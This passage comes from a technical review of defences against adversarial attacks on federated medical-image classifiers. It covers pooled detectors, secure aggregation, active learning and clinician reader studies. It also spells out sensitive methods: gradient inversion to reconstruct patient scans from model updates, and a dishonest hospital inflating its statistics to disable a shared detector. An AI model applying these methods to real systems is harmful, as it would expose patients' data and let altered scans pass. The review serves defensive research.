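If each detector flags scans whose feature is more than two standard deviations from its mean, A's own detector accepts values from 0 to 4. It wrongly flags B's normal scan, whose value of 7 is five standard deviations from A's mean. The pooled detector has a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24 and accepts values from about −0.5 to 8.5, so it accepts this scan. But if an attacker alters one of A's scans and moves its feature to 6, the pooled detector also accepts that scan, because 6 is only 0.9 standard deviations from the pooled mean. A's own detector would flag it at four standard deviations.

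Pooling has replaced a false alarm with a missed attack. Of the pooled variance of 5, only 1 comes from differences between patients at the same hospital. The other 4 comes from the gap between the hospitals, and an attack can fall within that gap and go undetected. Real scanners can differ enough for this to matter, as De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system showed when it made errors on an unfamiliar machine.

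The method in *Covariances for Free* (2024) sends even less information and makes the problem worse. Clients send only their counts and averages, and the server infers the covariance from how much the averages differ. This assumes that every client's features for a class follow the same distribution. In the example, the averages 2 and 6 would imply a variance of 16, because the calculation treats the gap between scanners as variation between patients. The detector would then accept anything from −4 to 12.

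A better compromise may be to pool the variance but keep the averages local. Each hospital subtracts its own average before squaring the features, so A and B each send a sum of 2, and the shared variance is (2 + 2)/4 = 1. Hospital A then measures scans from its own average of 2 and flags the altered one at 6, while B measures from 6 and accepts its normal scan at 7. Estimating a class average takes far fewer scans than estimating a covariance matrix, so this would also help small hospitals.

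This variant would work only if scanners shift the average without changing the spread, and if the hospital knows which scanner produced each image. When a patient brings a scan from hospital B to hospital A, the detector should use the average for B's machine. The file normally records which machine was used, but someone who can alter the pixels may be able to alter that entry too. The variant also needs testing on attacked scans.

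Federation has a clearer advantage in measuring false alarms. Ten hospitals with 3,000 clean scans each could together supply the 30,000 needed to confirm a false positive rate below 0.01%. Each would send only two counts, the scans checked and the scans flagged. The hospitals should also compare their individual rates, since a good average can hide one hospital whose scanner constantly triggers false alarms.

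### Training a detector network together

The hospitals could train a small detector network, of the kind Metzen and colleagues used, instead of fitting a Gaussian. Each hospital would train it on attacked copies of its own scans, and federated averaging would combine the weights. The network can learn patterns that a mean and covariance miss, and its training data comes from many scanners. But every hospital receives a copy of the detector, so a dishonest one can design attacks to evade it. The pooled Gaussian has the same weakness if the server shares its mean and covariance.

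Researchers have trained related detectors for unfamiliar images. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, describe earlier methods, including *FOOGD* (2024), that use federated learning to train a model of how data differ between sites and then apply it to new images. Their own method compares one new scan at a hospital with training scans that stay at the model's developer:

1. The hospital trains a copy of a network to output 1 for the new scan.
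2. The developer trains another copy to output 0 for its training scans, using only those with the diagnosis predicted for the new scan.
3. They average the two sets of weights, giving the developer's a weight of 0.8, and repeat.
4. If the network separates the new scan from the others within a few rounds, the scan is probably unusual.

Wagner and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks across four kinds of medical image. The AUC was 83.9% for chest X-rays with pacemakers, 88.0% for skin images with rulers and 66.6% for ultrasound images with text annotations. A Mahalanobis detector scored 55.5%, 72.7% and 60.8%, respectively.

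None of the tests used adversarial images. A pacemaker is a visible object, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect changes of one grey level. Processing each scan took 40 seconds to 4 minutes. At 1,000 scans a day, that would be 11 to 67 hours of computing, which is too slow for routine use on one machine.

### Checking each scan where it is read

A test-time check removes the need for a shared detector. To run Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise test, for example, each hospital would need only the shared classifier and a threshold set on its own clean scans. Nothing would have to leave the hospital, and the threshold would suit the local scanner. The researchers did not test it in a federation.

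The counterattack studied by Fime and colleagues did run in a simulated federation and includes a similar check, but its results were unreliable. The closest thing to a federated test of detection on medical images is by Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025), in *MedFedPure*. Their system has three parts:

1. A masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of clean scans, reconstructs the incoming scan. A large reconstruction error suggests an attack.
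2. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, cleans the suspicious scans.
3. A classifier adapted to the hospital makes the diagnosis.

The experiment used 3,000 brain MRI scans, ten simulated clients and projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.015, about four grey levels. Accuracy under attack was 87.3%, compared with 49.5% for pFedDef, a personalised form of federated adversarial training. Accuracy on untouched scans was nearly the same, at 97.7% and 98.3%.

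These figures don't show how well the detector works. Karami and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. The detector always flags the 18% of MRI scans with the largest errors, whether or not anyone has altered them, so a hospital with no attacks would still send 180 of every 1,000 scans for cleaning. If every test scan was attacked, cleaning 18% of them could raise accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, yet the accuracy gap with pFedDef was 38 points. Something else, perhaps a difference between the classifiers, must account for the rest. The paper also gives two values, 51.4% and 69.1%, for what appears to be the same test on photographs.

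The published algorithms train the autoencoder and the diffusion model on the whole dataset, not separately at each client. The check runs locally, but training the models this way would need the central archive that the hospitals were trying to avoid. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Reconstructing a scan from an update

Keeping scans in the hospital protects patients only if the model updates it sends out do not reveal the scans. The linear classifier used earlier shows how an update can reveal a scan. If the classifier gives a scan a probability p of disease and the correct label is y (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy), the slope of the loss is (p − y)x_i for the weight on pixel i and (p − y) for the constant b. Dividing the first slope by the second gives x_i, so anyone who receives these slopes can recover every pixel exactly. For example, with p = 0.82 and y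 = 1, the slope for b is −0.18. A pixel of 0.5 produces a slope of −0.09, and dividing −0.09 by −0.18 gives back 0.5.

With two scans in the batch, the hospital sends the average of their slopes, and there is only one number per pixel for two unknown values. Deep networks complicate the calculation further, so the attacker has to search for the image. This is called gradient inversion:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
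2. Compute the gradient that this image would have produced.
3. Measure how far it is from the gradient the hospital sent.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeat thousands of times.

The attacker could be the server itself, even if it runs the training correctly.

In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022) reconstructed chest X-rays from the updates of individual clients in a simulated federation of 36. The attack worked best late in training. They targeted the 31 clients with small datasets, some with fewer than ten images, and assumed the attacker could work out the labels. In *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data*, Das, Amini and Wu (2024) also report accurate reconstructions of skin, chest X-ray and brain MRI images. In the training method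 they describe, clients send the gradient itself, which is easier to invert than weights after many local steps.

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*. Their network turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. They used data from 102 patients at five centres, four of which took part in training. Even with one image per batch and 30,000 search steps, the attack recovered only a coarse outline of the head. Structural similarity to the real scan was at most 0.16, where 1 means identical.

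Raggio and colleagues credit this partly to batch normalisation, which rescales features using the mean and variance of the current batch. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that reconstructions of photographs were worse when the attacker lacked those batch statistics. According to *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), the statistics also change over several batches before a client reports, which adds errors to the reconstruction. But clients often share running averages of the statistics, and the strongest attacks in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) use these averages to infer the exact values. Hospitals could withhold the averages by keeping their normalisation layers local, but they would then lack the identical extractor that a pooled Gaussian detector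 needs.

An update can still leak information when reconstruction fails. In the same federation, Raggio and colleagues tried to tell whether a given scan had been in a centre's training data. Their attack reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, but the attacker needed to have the patient's MRI and CT scans already.

Pooled statistics usually reveal less than weights, but they can expose patients with rare diseases. If a hospital has only one patient with a diagnosis, the sum for that diagnosis is the patient's feature vector. Guan and colleagues reconstructed photographs clearly from single feature vectors, but poorly from the statistics of a client with four images of the same class. A hospital that adds one patient and sends new totals also exposes that patient's vector, which can be found by subtracting the old sum from the new one. The method by Wagner and colleagues carries a similar risk, because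 the hospital trains its copy of the network on a single scan before sending the weights. Random cropping and repeated training steps would make it harder to reconstruct the scan, but it is unclear by how much.

### Adding noise to updates

Differential privacy limits how much one scan can affect what leaves the hospital. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one scan and any set of possible results R,

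Pr[ M(D) ∈ R ] ≤ e^p · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ R ] + δ.

Here p is the privacy budget, which is usually written ε and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. δ is a small allowance for failure. In practice, the hospital caps the length of each image's gradient and then adds random noise scaled to that cap.

With p = 1, including a patient's scan can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With p = 6, the factor is about 400. This is a weak guarantee, although real attacks may achieve much less than it permits. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, both networks had an AUC of 0.94 without added noise. At p = 6, DenseNet121 stayed at 0.94 but ResNet50 fell to 0.76, so the effect of the noise on performance depends heavily on the network.

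Stricter privacy can reduce accuracy much more. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, tested three methods on COVID-19 images at p = 1. Two existing methods reached accuracies of 0.42 and 0.45. The team's new method, which adds more noise to scans that a simulated attack can reconstruct easily, reached 0.59. Das and colleagues found that random noise did not always prevent reconstruction, so a hospital cannot assume that adding some noise will protect its images.

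For pooled statistics, the server can add noise once, to the totals. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in a sum shifts the average by about 0.001 if there are 1,000 scans, but by 0.25 if there are only four, so it would distort the averages for rare diagnoses most. The covariance may be more sensitive to noise than the averages, because the Mahalanobis score divides by the variance in each direction. The score is most sensitive in directions where genuine scans hardly vary, and a little noise could swamp those small variances.

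### Hiding each hospital's contribution

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total without seeing each hospital's own sum. In the earlier example, A and B have sums of 4 and 12. They agree on a secret random number, called a mask, say 37. A adds it and sends 41, while B subtracts it and sends −25. The server adds these and gets 16, the correct total. In real systems, many pairs of clients share masks, and the arithmetic makes each masked value look random.

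Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution, but the published total can still reveal private information. Two hospitals are too few, because if A contributes 4 and B contributes 12, A can subtract its 4 from the total of 16 and learn B's number. The total can also expose a patient if only one hospital has cases of a rare disease.

It works well where the attack depends on separate updates. Raggio and colleagues found that it reduced the AUC of their membership attack to between 0.23 and 0.56, without a noticeable loss of image quality. They regard this as close to chance, but an attacker could turn the 0.23 into 0.77 by reversing the ranking. With so few patients, though, the 0.23 could be accidental. The amount of computation did not rise measurably with four training centres, but it would in a larger federation.

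Secure aggregation works for pooled statistics because the server needs only their totals. It also works for the variant with local averages, since each hospital can subtract its own average before sending anything. A detector network trained by federated averaging can use it too, as long as the server only adds or averages the weights.

### What the server can no longer inspect

Because secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution, it also hides sabotage. Suppose hospital A wants to disable the pooled detector and reports a sum of squares of 390 instead of 10. The total rises from 84 to 464, and the pooled variance becomes 464/4 − 4² = 100. The detector now accepts anything from −16 to 24, which includes every altered scan in the example. The server could flag A's figure as implausible if it were unmasked, but secure aggregation reveals only the total.

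The same conflict affects network weights. When Raggio and colleagues replaced one centre's training images with noise, the average error at another centre rose from 87 to 504 Hounsfield units, the unit of density in CT. Taking the median of the centres' weights instead of their average brought the error down to 89. The researchers call secure aggregation and the median complementary defences, but they tested the two against different attacks. Combining them is not simple, because the server cannot calculate a median from a total. The median helped less when the images contained only 10% noise, which is hard to tell from ordinary differences between centres.

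More elaborate inspection needs even more access, because the server has to see each client's update. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI*, Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026) score every update on six measures, including its size, its direction and its contribution to accuracy. Their F1 score was at least 0.98 for detecting updates that attackers had multiplied by a large factor, but below 0.50 for updates with reversed signs or updates from clients with wrong labels. The checks missed many of these attackers, although the model stayed accurate.

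How a federation should combine its hospitals' updates depends on whether it distrusts the server or the hospitals more. If the hospitals trust one another but not the server, secure aggregation is the better choice. If they trust an audited server but worry that a member might be compromised, the server should see individual updates, perhaps with noise added for privacy. The server could also combine updates from small groups of hospitals and inspect only each group's total, which would give some protection against both the server and a compromised hospital.

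Whichever they choose, each hospital can test the finished detector on its own clean scans and on attacked copies it makes of them. This test would expose the inflated variance at once, because the detector would miss attacks it should flag. It would not identify the hospital responsible, and it might not reveal a subtler change that weakened the detector against only one kind of attack.

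## Active learning on unlabelled scans as a defence

Adversarial training and most detectors need scans with reliable diagnoses, but hospitals have many more scans than their experts have time to label. Active learning helps to choose the scans most worth labelling. *Mitigating adversarial evasion attacks by deep active learning for medical image classification* (Ahmed, Lin and Srivastava, 2022) proposed also using it to protect a federation of hospitals against attacked scans. There is good evidence that active learning reduces the number of labels needed, but very little evidence that it stops attacks.

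### Choosing scans by entropy

In pool-based active learning, a hospital starts with a small set of labelled scans and a large pool of unlabelled ones:

1. The computer trains the classifier on the labelled scans.
2. The classifier gives each scan in the pool a probability for every diagnosis.
3. A selection rule ranks the scans, and an expert labels those at the top of the list.
4. The newly labelled scans join the training set, and the cycle repeats.

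A common rule picks the scans with the highest entropy,

H = − Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of diagnosis c. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the diagnoses. Suppose a retinal scan gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The maximum for four diagnoses is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A scan with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.17. The expert would label the scan with 1.28, because a label for the other would probably just confirm the classifier's answer.

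Adversarial perturbations can also help choose which images to label. *Adaptive Adversarial Samples Based Active Learning for Medical Image Classification* (Ma, An and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that selected the images needing the smallest perturbation to change the model's answer, since these lie closest to the decision boundary. This reduces the labelling needed but does not defend the model.

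In a federation, each hospital ranks its own unlabelled scans and its own experts do the labelling. The hospital can use both the shared model and its own locally trained copy. *Federated Active Learning Framework for Efficient Annotation Strategy in Skin-lesion Classification* (Deng, Yang and Suzuki, 2024) averages the two models' probabilities before computing the entropy. If one model gives "normal" a probability of 0.97 and the other gives "drusen" 0.97, each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.17. Their average, (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01), has an entropy of 0.79, so disagreement between the models moves the scan up the list.

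Softmax probabilities can be too confident when hospitals' images differ, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Think Twice Before Selection*. Their network outputs an amount of evidence e_c for each diagnosis, and the probability is

p_c = (e_c + 1) / Σ_k (e_k + 1).

A scan with no evidence for any of four diagnoses gets a probability of 0.25 for each, and so does a scan with 30 units of evidence for each. The entropy is the same, but the first scan is unfamiliar to the network, while the second is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues' selection rule measures both kinds of uncertainty and avoids selecting many near-identical images.

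### Labels saved in medical studies

Deng and colleagues divided 10,490 skin images among four hospitals according to where they were taken. Labelling half of the training images, selected by active learning, gave an accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a random half and 86.3% for all the labels.

In *Temporal Model-Based Federated Active Medical Image Classification*, Yan, Feng and colleagues select images whose feature vectors vary between models saved at different stages of training. They also spread the selection across the predicted diagnoses, because the most uncertain images tend to come from a few difficult classes. In *FIDAL*, Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni (2026) add images that do not belong in the pool, such as ordinary photographs among magnified images of skin. Their method tries to reject these before an expert sees them.

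The next table compares the studies. The last two studies use balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, for skin images with several diagnoses and for mammograms. Some of the labelled shares and full-label figures are calculated from the numbers in the papers.

| Study and images | Share labelled | Accuracy, selected, % | Accuracy, random, % | Accuracy, all labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
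| Deng and colleagues, skin | 50% | 86.2 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, breast cancer tissue | 3.4% | 97.3 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Yan and colleagues, breast cancer tissue | 3.4% | 98.1 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Yan and colleagues, skin | up to 57% | 70.5 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni, skin | 42% | 71.1 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni, mammograms | 7% | 69.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 |

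Labelling a random 3.4% of the breast cancer tissue images gave about 98% of the accuracy reached with every label, probably because the archive contains hundreds of thousands of similar image patches. Most of the reduction in labelling therefore did not depend on how the images were selected. Selection mattered more for skin images, where some diagnoses are rare. Training on the selected images even worked better than training on all of them, perhaps because common moles made up less of the selected set.

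The figures from Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni are somewhat optimistic because each method is reported at its best round. On mammograms, random selection peaked later, at 9% of the images rather than 7%. The methods' rankings also changed with the pool. Chen and colleagues' method beat random selection in their own tests, but on mammograms with artifacts it reached 53.7%, well below random selection.

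The number of labels is only a rough measure of the work saved. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni estimate that avoiding irrelevant mammograms saved 7 to 29 hours, at 59 seconds per image. At that speed, labelling their 16,000 selected images would take about 262 hours, and labelling the whole archive about 3,650. These times would not apply to an expert outlining a tumour slice by slice. The review *Beyond uncertainty in modern active learning for trustworthy AI* warns against treating such different tasks as equivalent.

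None of these studies reports accuracy on attacked images. They show that a federation can train a good classifier with fewer labels, and those labels could then support adversarial training. It is an open question whether the selected images are also the best ones for adversarial training.

### Why a successful attack escapes selection

Entropy depends entirely on the model's probabilities, which an attacker tries to change. In the earlier worked example, the linear classifier gave a diseased retina a score of 1.5, and each grey level of perturbation lowered that score by about 2.0.

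| Scan | Score | Probability of disease | Entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Attacked, one grey level | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Attacked, two grey levels | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The smaller attack leaves the scan near the decision boundary, where the entropy of the model's prediction is close to 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so the scan would probably be selected for an expert to review. The larger attack produces a confident wrong answer with lower entropy than the untouched scan, so the selection rule does not select it. The attacker does not need to know that active learning is in use, because PGD keeps increasing the loss after the diagnosis has changed.

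Real networks often behave this way, as Finlayson and colleagues' classifiers did. Smith (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describes confident errors as typical of adversarial images. In one experiment from *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), PGD made the attacked model very confident about the altered images. Ahmed and colleagues also note that attacks can raise confidence, although their method relies on entropy.

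Some attacks do raise entropy. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), attacked recordings had higher entropy than genuine ones. Some image attacks, including Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's, stop as soon as the model's answer changes. High entropy may therefore reveal a weak or unfinished attack, but low entropy does not indicate whether a scan is genuine.

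Selecting by entropy does pick out some unusual images. In Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni's skin experiment, 39% of the pool consisted of photographs that did not belong there. After five rounds of entropy selection, they made up 53% of the labelled images, compared with 39% under random selection. Classifiers are often unsure about images from the wrong kind of camera, but an attacker alters an image to make the classifier confident.

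Rules that compare several models might do better. An attack that fools the shared model but not the local copy would raise Deng and colleagues' combined entropy, and Yan and colleagues' rule might flag one that fools only the latest model. But an attack that fools one of a federation's models often fools the others too, and a dishonest member could save earlier models and attack them all together.

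#### Confident answers as training labels

Some systems train on a model's confident errors, which makes those errors more dangerous. *Class-Aware Active Annotation in Federated Semi-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Classification* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's confident answers as pseudo-labels and sends only some of the uncertain scans to experts. It chooses these by grouping the uncertain scans by features and picking the one with the highest entropy from each group.

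When experts labelled 20% of the images, this improved disease detection. On brain CT, average recall (the share of each class that the model identifies correctly) was 56.2%, compared with 42.9% for federated averaging on the labelled images alone. On skin images, it was 64.1%, compared with 42.3%.

If an attack makes the model confident in a wrong diagnosis, the scan could bypass the expert and enter the training set with that diagnosis as its label. The evasion attack would then also be a poisoning attack. Xue and colleagues generate pseudo-labels with a separate local model, which might resist an attack computed on the shared model, but they did not test this. The same concern applies to *FAST* (2025), which uses a large pre-trained model to supply labels.

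The confidence needed for a pseudo-label varies with the diagnosis:

τ(c) = β(c) + 0.85 − std(β),

where β(c) is the share of labelled scans with diagnosis c and std(β) is the standard deviation of these shares. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the threshold for each rarer diagnosis is 0.10 + 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.65. An attack towards a rare diagnosis would therefore need less confidence to enter the training set. For the common diagnosis, the formula gives 1.25, which no probability can reach, so a working system presumably caps it.

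### The centroid active learning method

Ahmed and colleagues try to remove attacked scans before entropy selection begins. Their centroid active learning method (CALM) works as follows:

1. Each hospital runs its unlabelled scans through a network pre-trained on ImageNet and keeps the feature vectors.
2. A clustering algorithm starts with two random centres. It assigns each scan to the more similar centre, moves each centre to the average of its scans, and repeats until the centres stop moving.
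3. The hospital treats one cluster as adversarial and leaves it out.
4. The classifier diagnoses the remaining scans, and the hospital selects those with high entropy.
5. An expert looks at each selected scan, together with the predicted diagnosis and its confidence, and validates the label.
6. The hospital retrains its model and sends the weights to the server for federated averaging.

The algorithm compares a scan's feature vector t with a centre e by cosine similarity,

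cos(t, e) = t · e / (‖t‖ ‖e‖).

This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as identical.

Removing suspicious scans first makes sense because selection by entropy would miss those the model classifies confidently. This step also needs no examples of attacks for training. But the features come from a network trained on everyday photographs, and an attack on the diagnostic model may not change them much. Minagi and colleagues' work suggests that networks with the same pre-training keep similar weaknesses, so the features probably change somewhat. Only a detection test could show whether an attack changes them more than they differ between two patients.

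Ahmed and colleagues tested CALM on 1,000 retinal OCT images from Kermany and colleagues' collection, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. They balanced the four diagnoses and distributed the images randomly among four simulated institutes. For every clean image, they added one altered by FGSM, with a perturbation budget of 0.002 to 0.004. If the images are rounded to the nearest grey level when saved as ordinary image files, both ends of that range become a change of one level.

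| Accuracy | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacked images | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| With attacked images | 0.88 | 0.92 |

At face value, these losses are small. *Applications, image analysis, and interpretation of computer vision in medical imaging* (Matsuzaka and Iyoda, 2026) cites a VGG16 classifier for MRI whose accuracy fell from 96% to 32% under FGSM. The comparison is rough because the scans differ.

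The paper does not make clear what its accuracy with attacked images measures. If half of the test images were attacked and the classifier diagnosed every test image, InceptionV3's 0.92 would be the average of 0.96 on clean images and 0.88 on attacked ones. If the clustering had removed most attacked images first, the 0.92 would mainly reflect accuracy on clean images. A detection rate and a false positive rate would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper reports neither.

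The good results may come from adversarial training rather than clustering, since each institute's data contained as many attacked images as clean ones. The researchers compared CALM with federated averaging on adversarial samples and reported 81% to 95% for CALM and 32% to 88% for the alternatives, so the ranges overlap. A clearer test would be to train the same model on the same labelled images with the clustering step switched off.

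### Inconsistencies in the reported results

The abstract gives 95% accuracy, which the conclusion describes as accuracy "against fabricated inputs". The text also gives a range of 95% to 81% for fabricated data and 85% against adversarial examples, while the table gives 92% for the better network. The 95% may be the best result at one attack strength, but it does not represent the method's overall performance under attack.

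A further table shows how InceptionV3 classified images in the test with adversarial samples:

| True diagnosis | Normal | Neovascularisation | Macular oedema | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neovascularisation | 0 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Macular oedema | 5 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| Drusen | 1 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

The original does not specify whether the rows or the columns are the true diagnoses. The rows are more likely, because their totals (39, 42, 39 and 40) are nearly equal, as they should be in a balanced test.

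The model classified 147 of the table's 160 images correctly, or 91.9%, which matches the reported 0.92. But the researchers describe a test set of 200 images, or 400 if each had an attacked copy. The images may instead come from a validation split of the training data, since 160 is a fifth of 800. With only 160 images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 88% to 96%.

The errors were also concentrated in diabetic macular oedema. The model missed 8 of 39 cases (21%) and classified 5 of those 8 as normal. A clinic relying on the model might send those five patients home untreated. The table does not separate clean images from attacked ones, so the attack may not have caused these errors.

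The results for individual hospitals are harder to explain. Ahmed and colleagues tested each client's model on every client's images, before and after federated training. On its own images, each model improved:

| Accuracy on own images | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Federated training | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

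On other clients' images, all 12 figures were identical before and after federation. One was 0.62, and the other 11 were between 0.001 and 0.06. Guessing among four equally common diagnoses would give 0.25.

These figures are too low for a random division of the images, since a model trained at one client should then do about as well at another. The paper also describes the clients' distributions as non-overlapping. If each client had mostly one diagnosis, a local model might well fail on the others' images, but federated training should then have raised the figures, because its purpose is to combine knowledge from different clients. A single shared model would also have the same accuracy on client 2's images whichever client ran it, yet the table lists 0.62, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.001.

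Accuracy after federation averaged 28% across all 16 combinations. The most charitable explanation is that the researchers mistakenly copied the off-diagonal figures from the earlier table. As printed, the results do not show that the hospitals gained a model that works on one another's patients.

### Two clusters on an ordinary day

The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, whether or not anyone has attacked the scans. The test used a very favourable mixture, with equal numbers of attacked and clean images.

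To see how much this matters in a simplified case, suppose the feature vector is a single number, genuine scans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and attacked scans follow the same distribution shifted by 4. Standard two-cluster k-means places the boundary to minimise the sum of squared distances between scans and their cluster centres. For the next table, assume that the hospital somehow always rejects the cluster containing the attacks.

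| Scans in the pool | Genuine scans rejected | Attacked scans caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 genuine, 500 attacked | 11 | 489 |
| 1,000 genuine, none attacked | about 500 | none to catch |
| 999 genuine, 1 attacked | about 500 | 1 |

When there are equal numbers of genuine and attacked scans, the boundary falls halfway between the two groups, and only 2.3% of each group lands on the wrong side. Without any attacked scans, the algorithm splits the genuine scans in half. Adding one attacked scan barely moves the boundary, so the hospital would have to reject about half of its genuine scans to catch it.

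The algorithm could isolate the single attacked scan only if doing so reduced the sum of squared distances more than splitting the genuine scans would. Splitting 999 genuine scans reduces the sum by 999 × 2/π ≈ 636. Isolating a scan at distance d reduces it by about d², so d would have to exceed roughly √636 ≈ 25 standard deviations. CALM uses cosine similarity, but for vectors of length 1 this is nearly the same as grouping by distance, because the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(t, e).

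Real scans also form clusters when there is no attack. The two clusters might be healthy and diseased retinas, or scans from two different scanners. If 100 of 1,000 patients had neovascularisation and the hospital rejected the smaller cluster, it could remove all 100 patients' scans from training.

#### Which cluster is adversarial?

Ahmed and colleagues describe how the clusters form, but not how the hospital decides which one is adversarial. The hospital could not use cluster size in their experiment, because the clean and attacked groups were equal. In practice, attacked scans would be rare, but many diseases are rare too, so a small cluster could be either.

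A better rule would compare both clusters with scans known to be genuine and accept both if each was similar enough to those scans. This would need a threshold set on clean scans. The hospital could then apply that threshold directly to each scan, as the Mahalanobis detector does, so clustering would add little.

Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni use a split of this kind to reject irrelevant images. Each hospital fits a Gaussian to the features of its labelled images and scores every image in the pool by how well it fits. Otsu's method then finds the threshold that best separates the scores into two groups, which for a single score is the same as two-cluster k-means. The Gaussian describes images already known to be relevant, so the hospital rejects the group with the lower scores.

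| Images | Irrelevant images in the pool | Irrelevant images caught | Relevant images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 39% | 91% | 1% |
| Breast cancer tissue | 38% | 92% | 2% |
| Mammograms | 5–13%, by hospital | 57% | 23% |

At these rates, the split would reject 57 artifacts and 207 good images from a pool of 1,000 mammograms with 100 artifacts. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni attribute the poor result to the pre-trained network, which gave artifacts and ordinary mammograms similar features. The smaller share of artifacts probably also made the split harder. The artifacts were visible objects such as breast implants and skin markers, so an automatic split would probably be no better at separating out images with changes of one grey level.

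CALM, like other defences, may also be vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works, and Ahmed and colleagues report no tests against adaptive attacks. Because networks pre-trained on ImageNet are easy to download, an attacker could look for a perturbation that changes the diagnosis while keeping the feature vector close to the centre of the genuine scans.

### What an expert can add

An expert can help detect a manipulated scan without noticing the manipulation. An ophthalmologist who reads a slightly altered scan should still see the disease and label it correctly. If the model's label differs, the disagreement is a warning. This matters because five radiologists in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* recognised only 29% to 71% of altered mammograms as altered.

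The expert should label the scan before seeing the model's answer. In CALM, the expert receives the predicted diagnosis and its confidence, and a high-confidence prediction could influence how the expert reads a difficult scan. Ahmed and colleagues used a public dataset that already had labels and describe no trial with clinicians, so their experiment does not show how often experts would correct the model.

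Selection also matters, because experts can only correct the scans they see. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day, an attacker has altered one of them, and an expert has time to review 50. If the classifier gives the altered scan a confident wrong diagnosis, entropy selection will almost certainly leave it out. Choosing all 50 at random would include it 5% of the time. Reserving 10 of the 50 places for random scans would give a 1% chance per day of including it and still leave 40 for the uncertain scans that improve the classifier most.

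Random review is more useful when attacks are common. In the earlier example, a clinic had altered 50 of every 1,000 scans. If the model is wrong on 5% of genuine scans, experts reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen scans from an honest clinic would disagree with it 50 times, give or take 7. At the dishonest clinic, they would disagree about 97 times. The insurer would still have to rule out a new scanner as the cause of the extra disagreements, but this check doesn't depend on any feature vector that the attacker could imitate.

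A corrected scan can also go into the training set, but this improves robustness only slightly. With adversarial training, the hospital can already generate as many attacked copies of its labelled scans as it likes, aimed at the model's current weights, whereas an attacked scan collected last month exploits the weak points of an older model. A real attack would be more valuable if it used a method that the hospital had not included in training.

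Active learning may come too late to protect the patient whose scan was altered. It usually draws on a pool of stored scans, and days or weeks may pass before an expert labels one. By then, the clinic may already have acted on the wrong diagnosis. The expert's label can still keep the error out of the next model, so active learning is better suited to preventing poisoning than evasion. To stop an evasion attack, the expert would have to read the scan before anyone used the model's answer.

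## Evidence from clinicians, hospitals and regulators

An expert who reads a scan independently can correct a wrong diagnosis without suspecting that anyone has altered the image. Several research groups have tested whether clinicians notice the tampering itself. There is much less evidence on whether anyone attacks hospital models in practice, or on how well a defence would work in patient care.

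### Tumours added to and removed from mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou et al., 2021) used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and follow-up of at least a year found no cancer in the other 918. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the data and kept 10% for testing, with each woman's images in only one subset.

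The researchers altered the test images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. "Adversarial" here refers to this training method, not to adversarial images. One generator added cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms, and another removed cancerous tissue from diseased ones.

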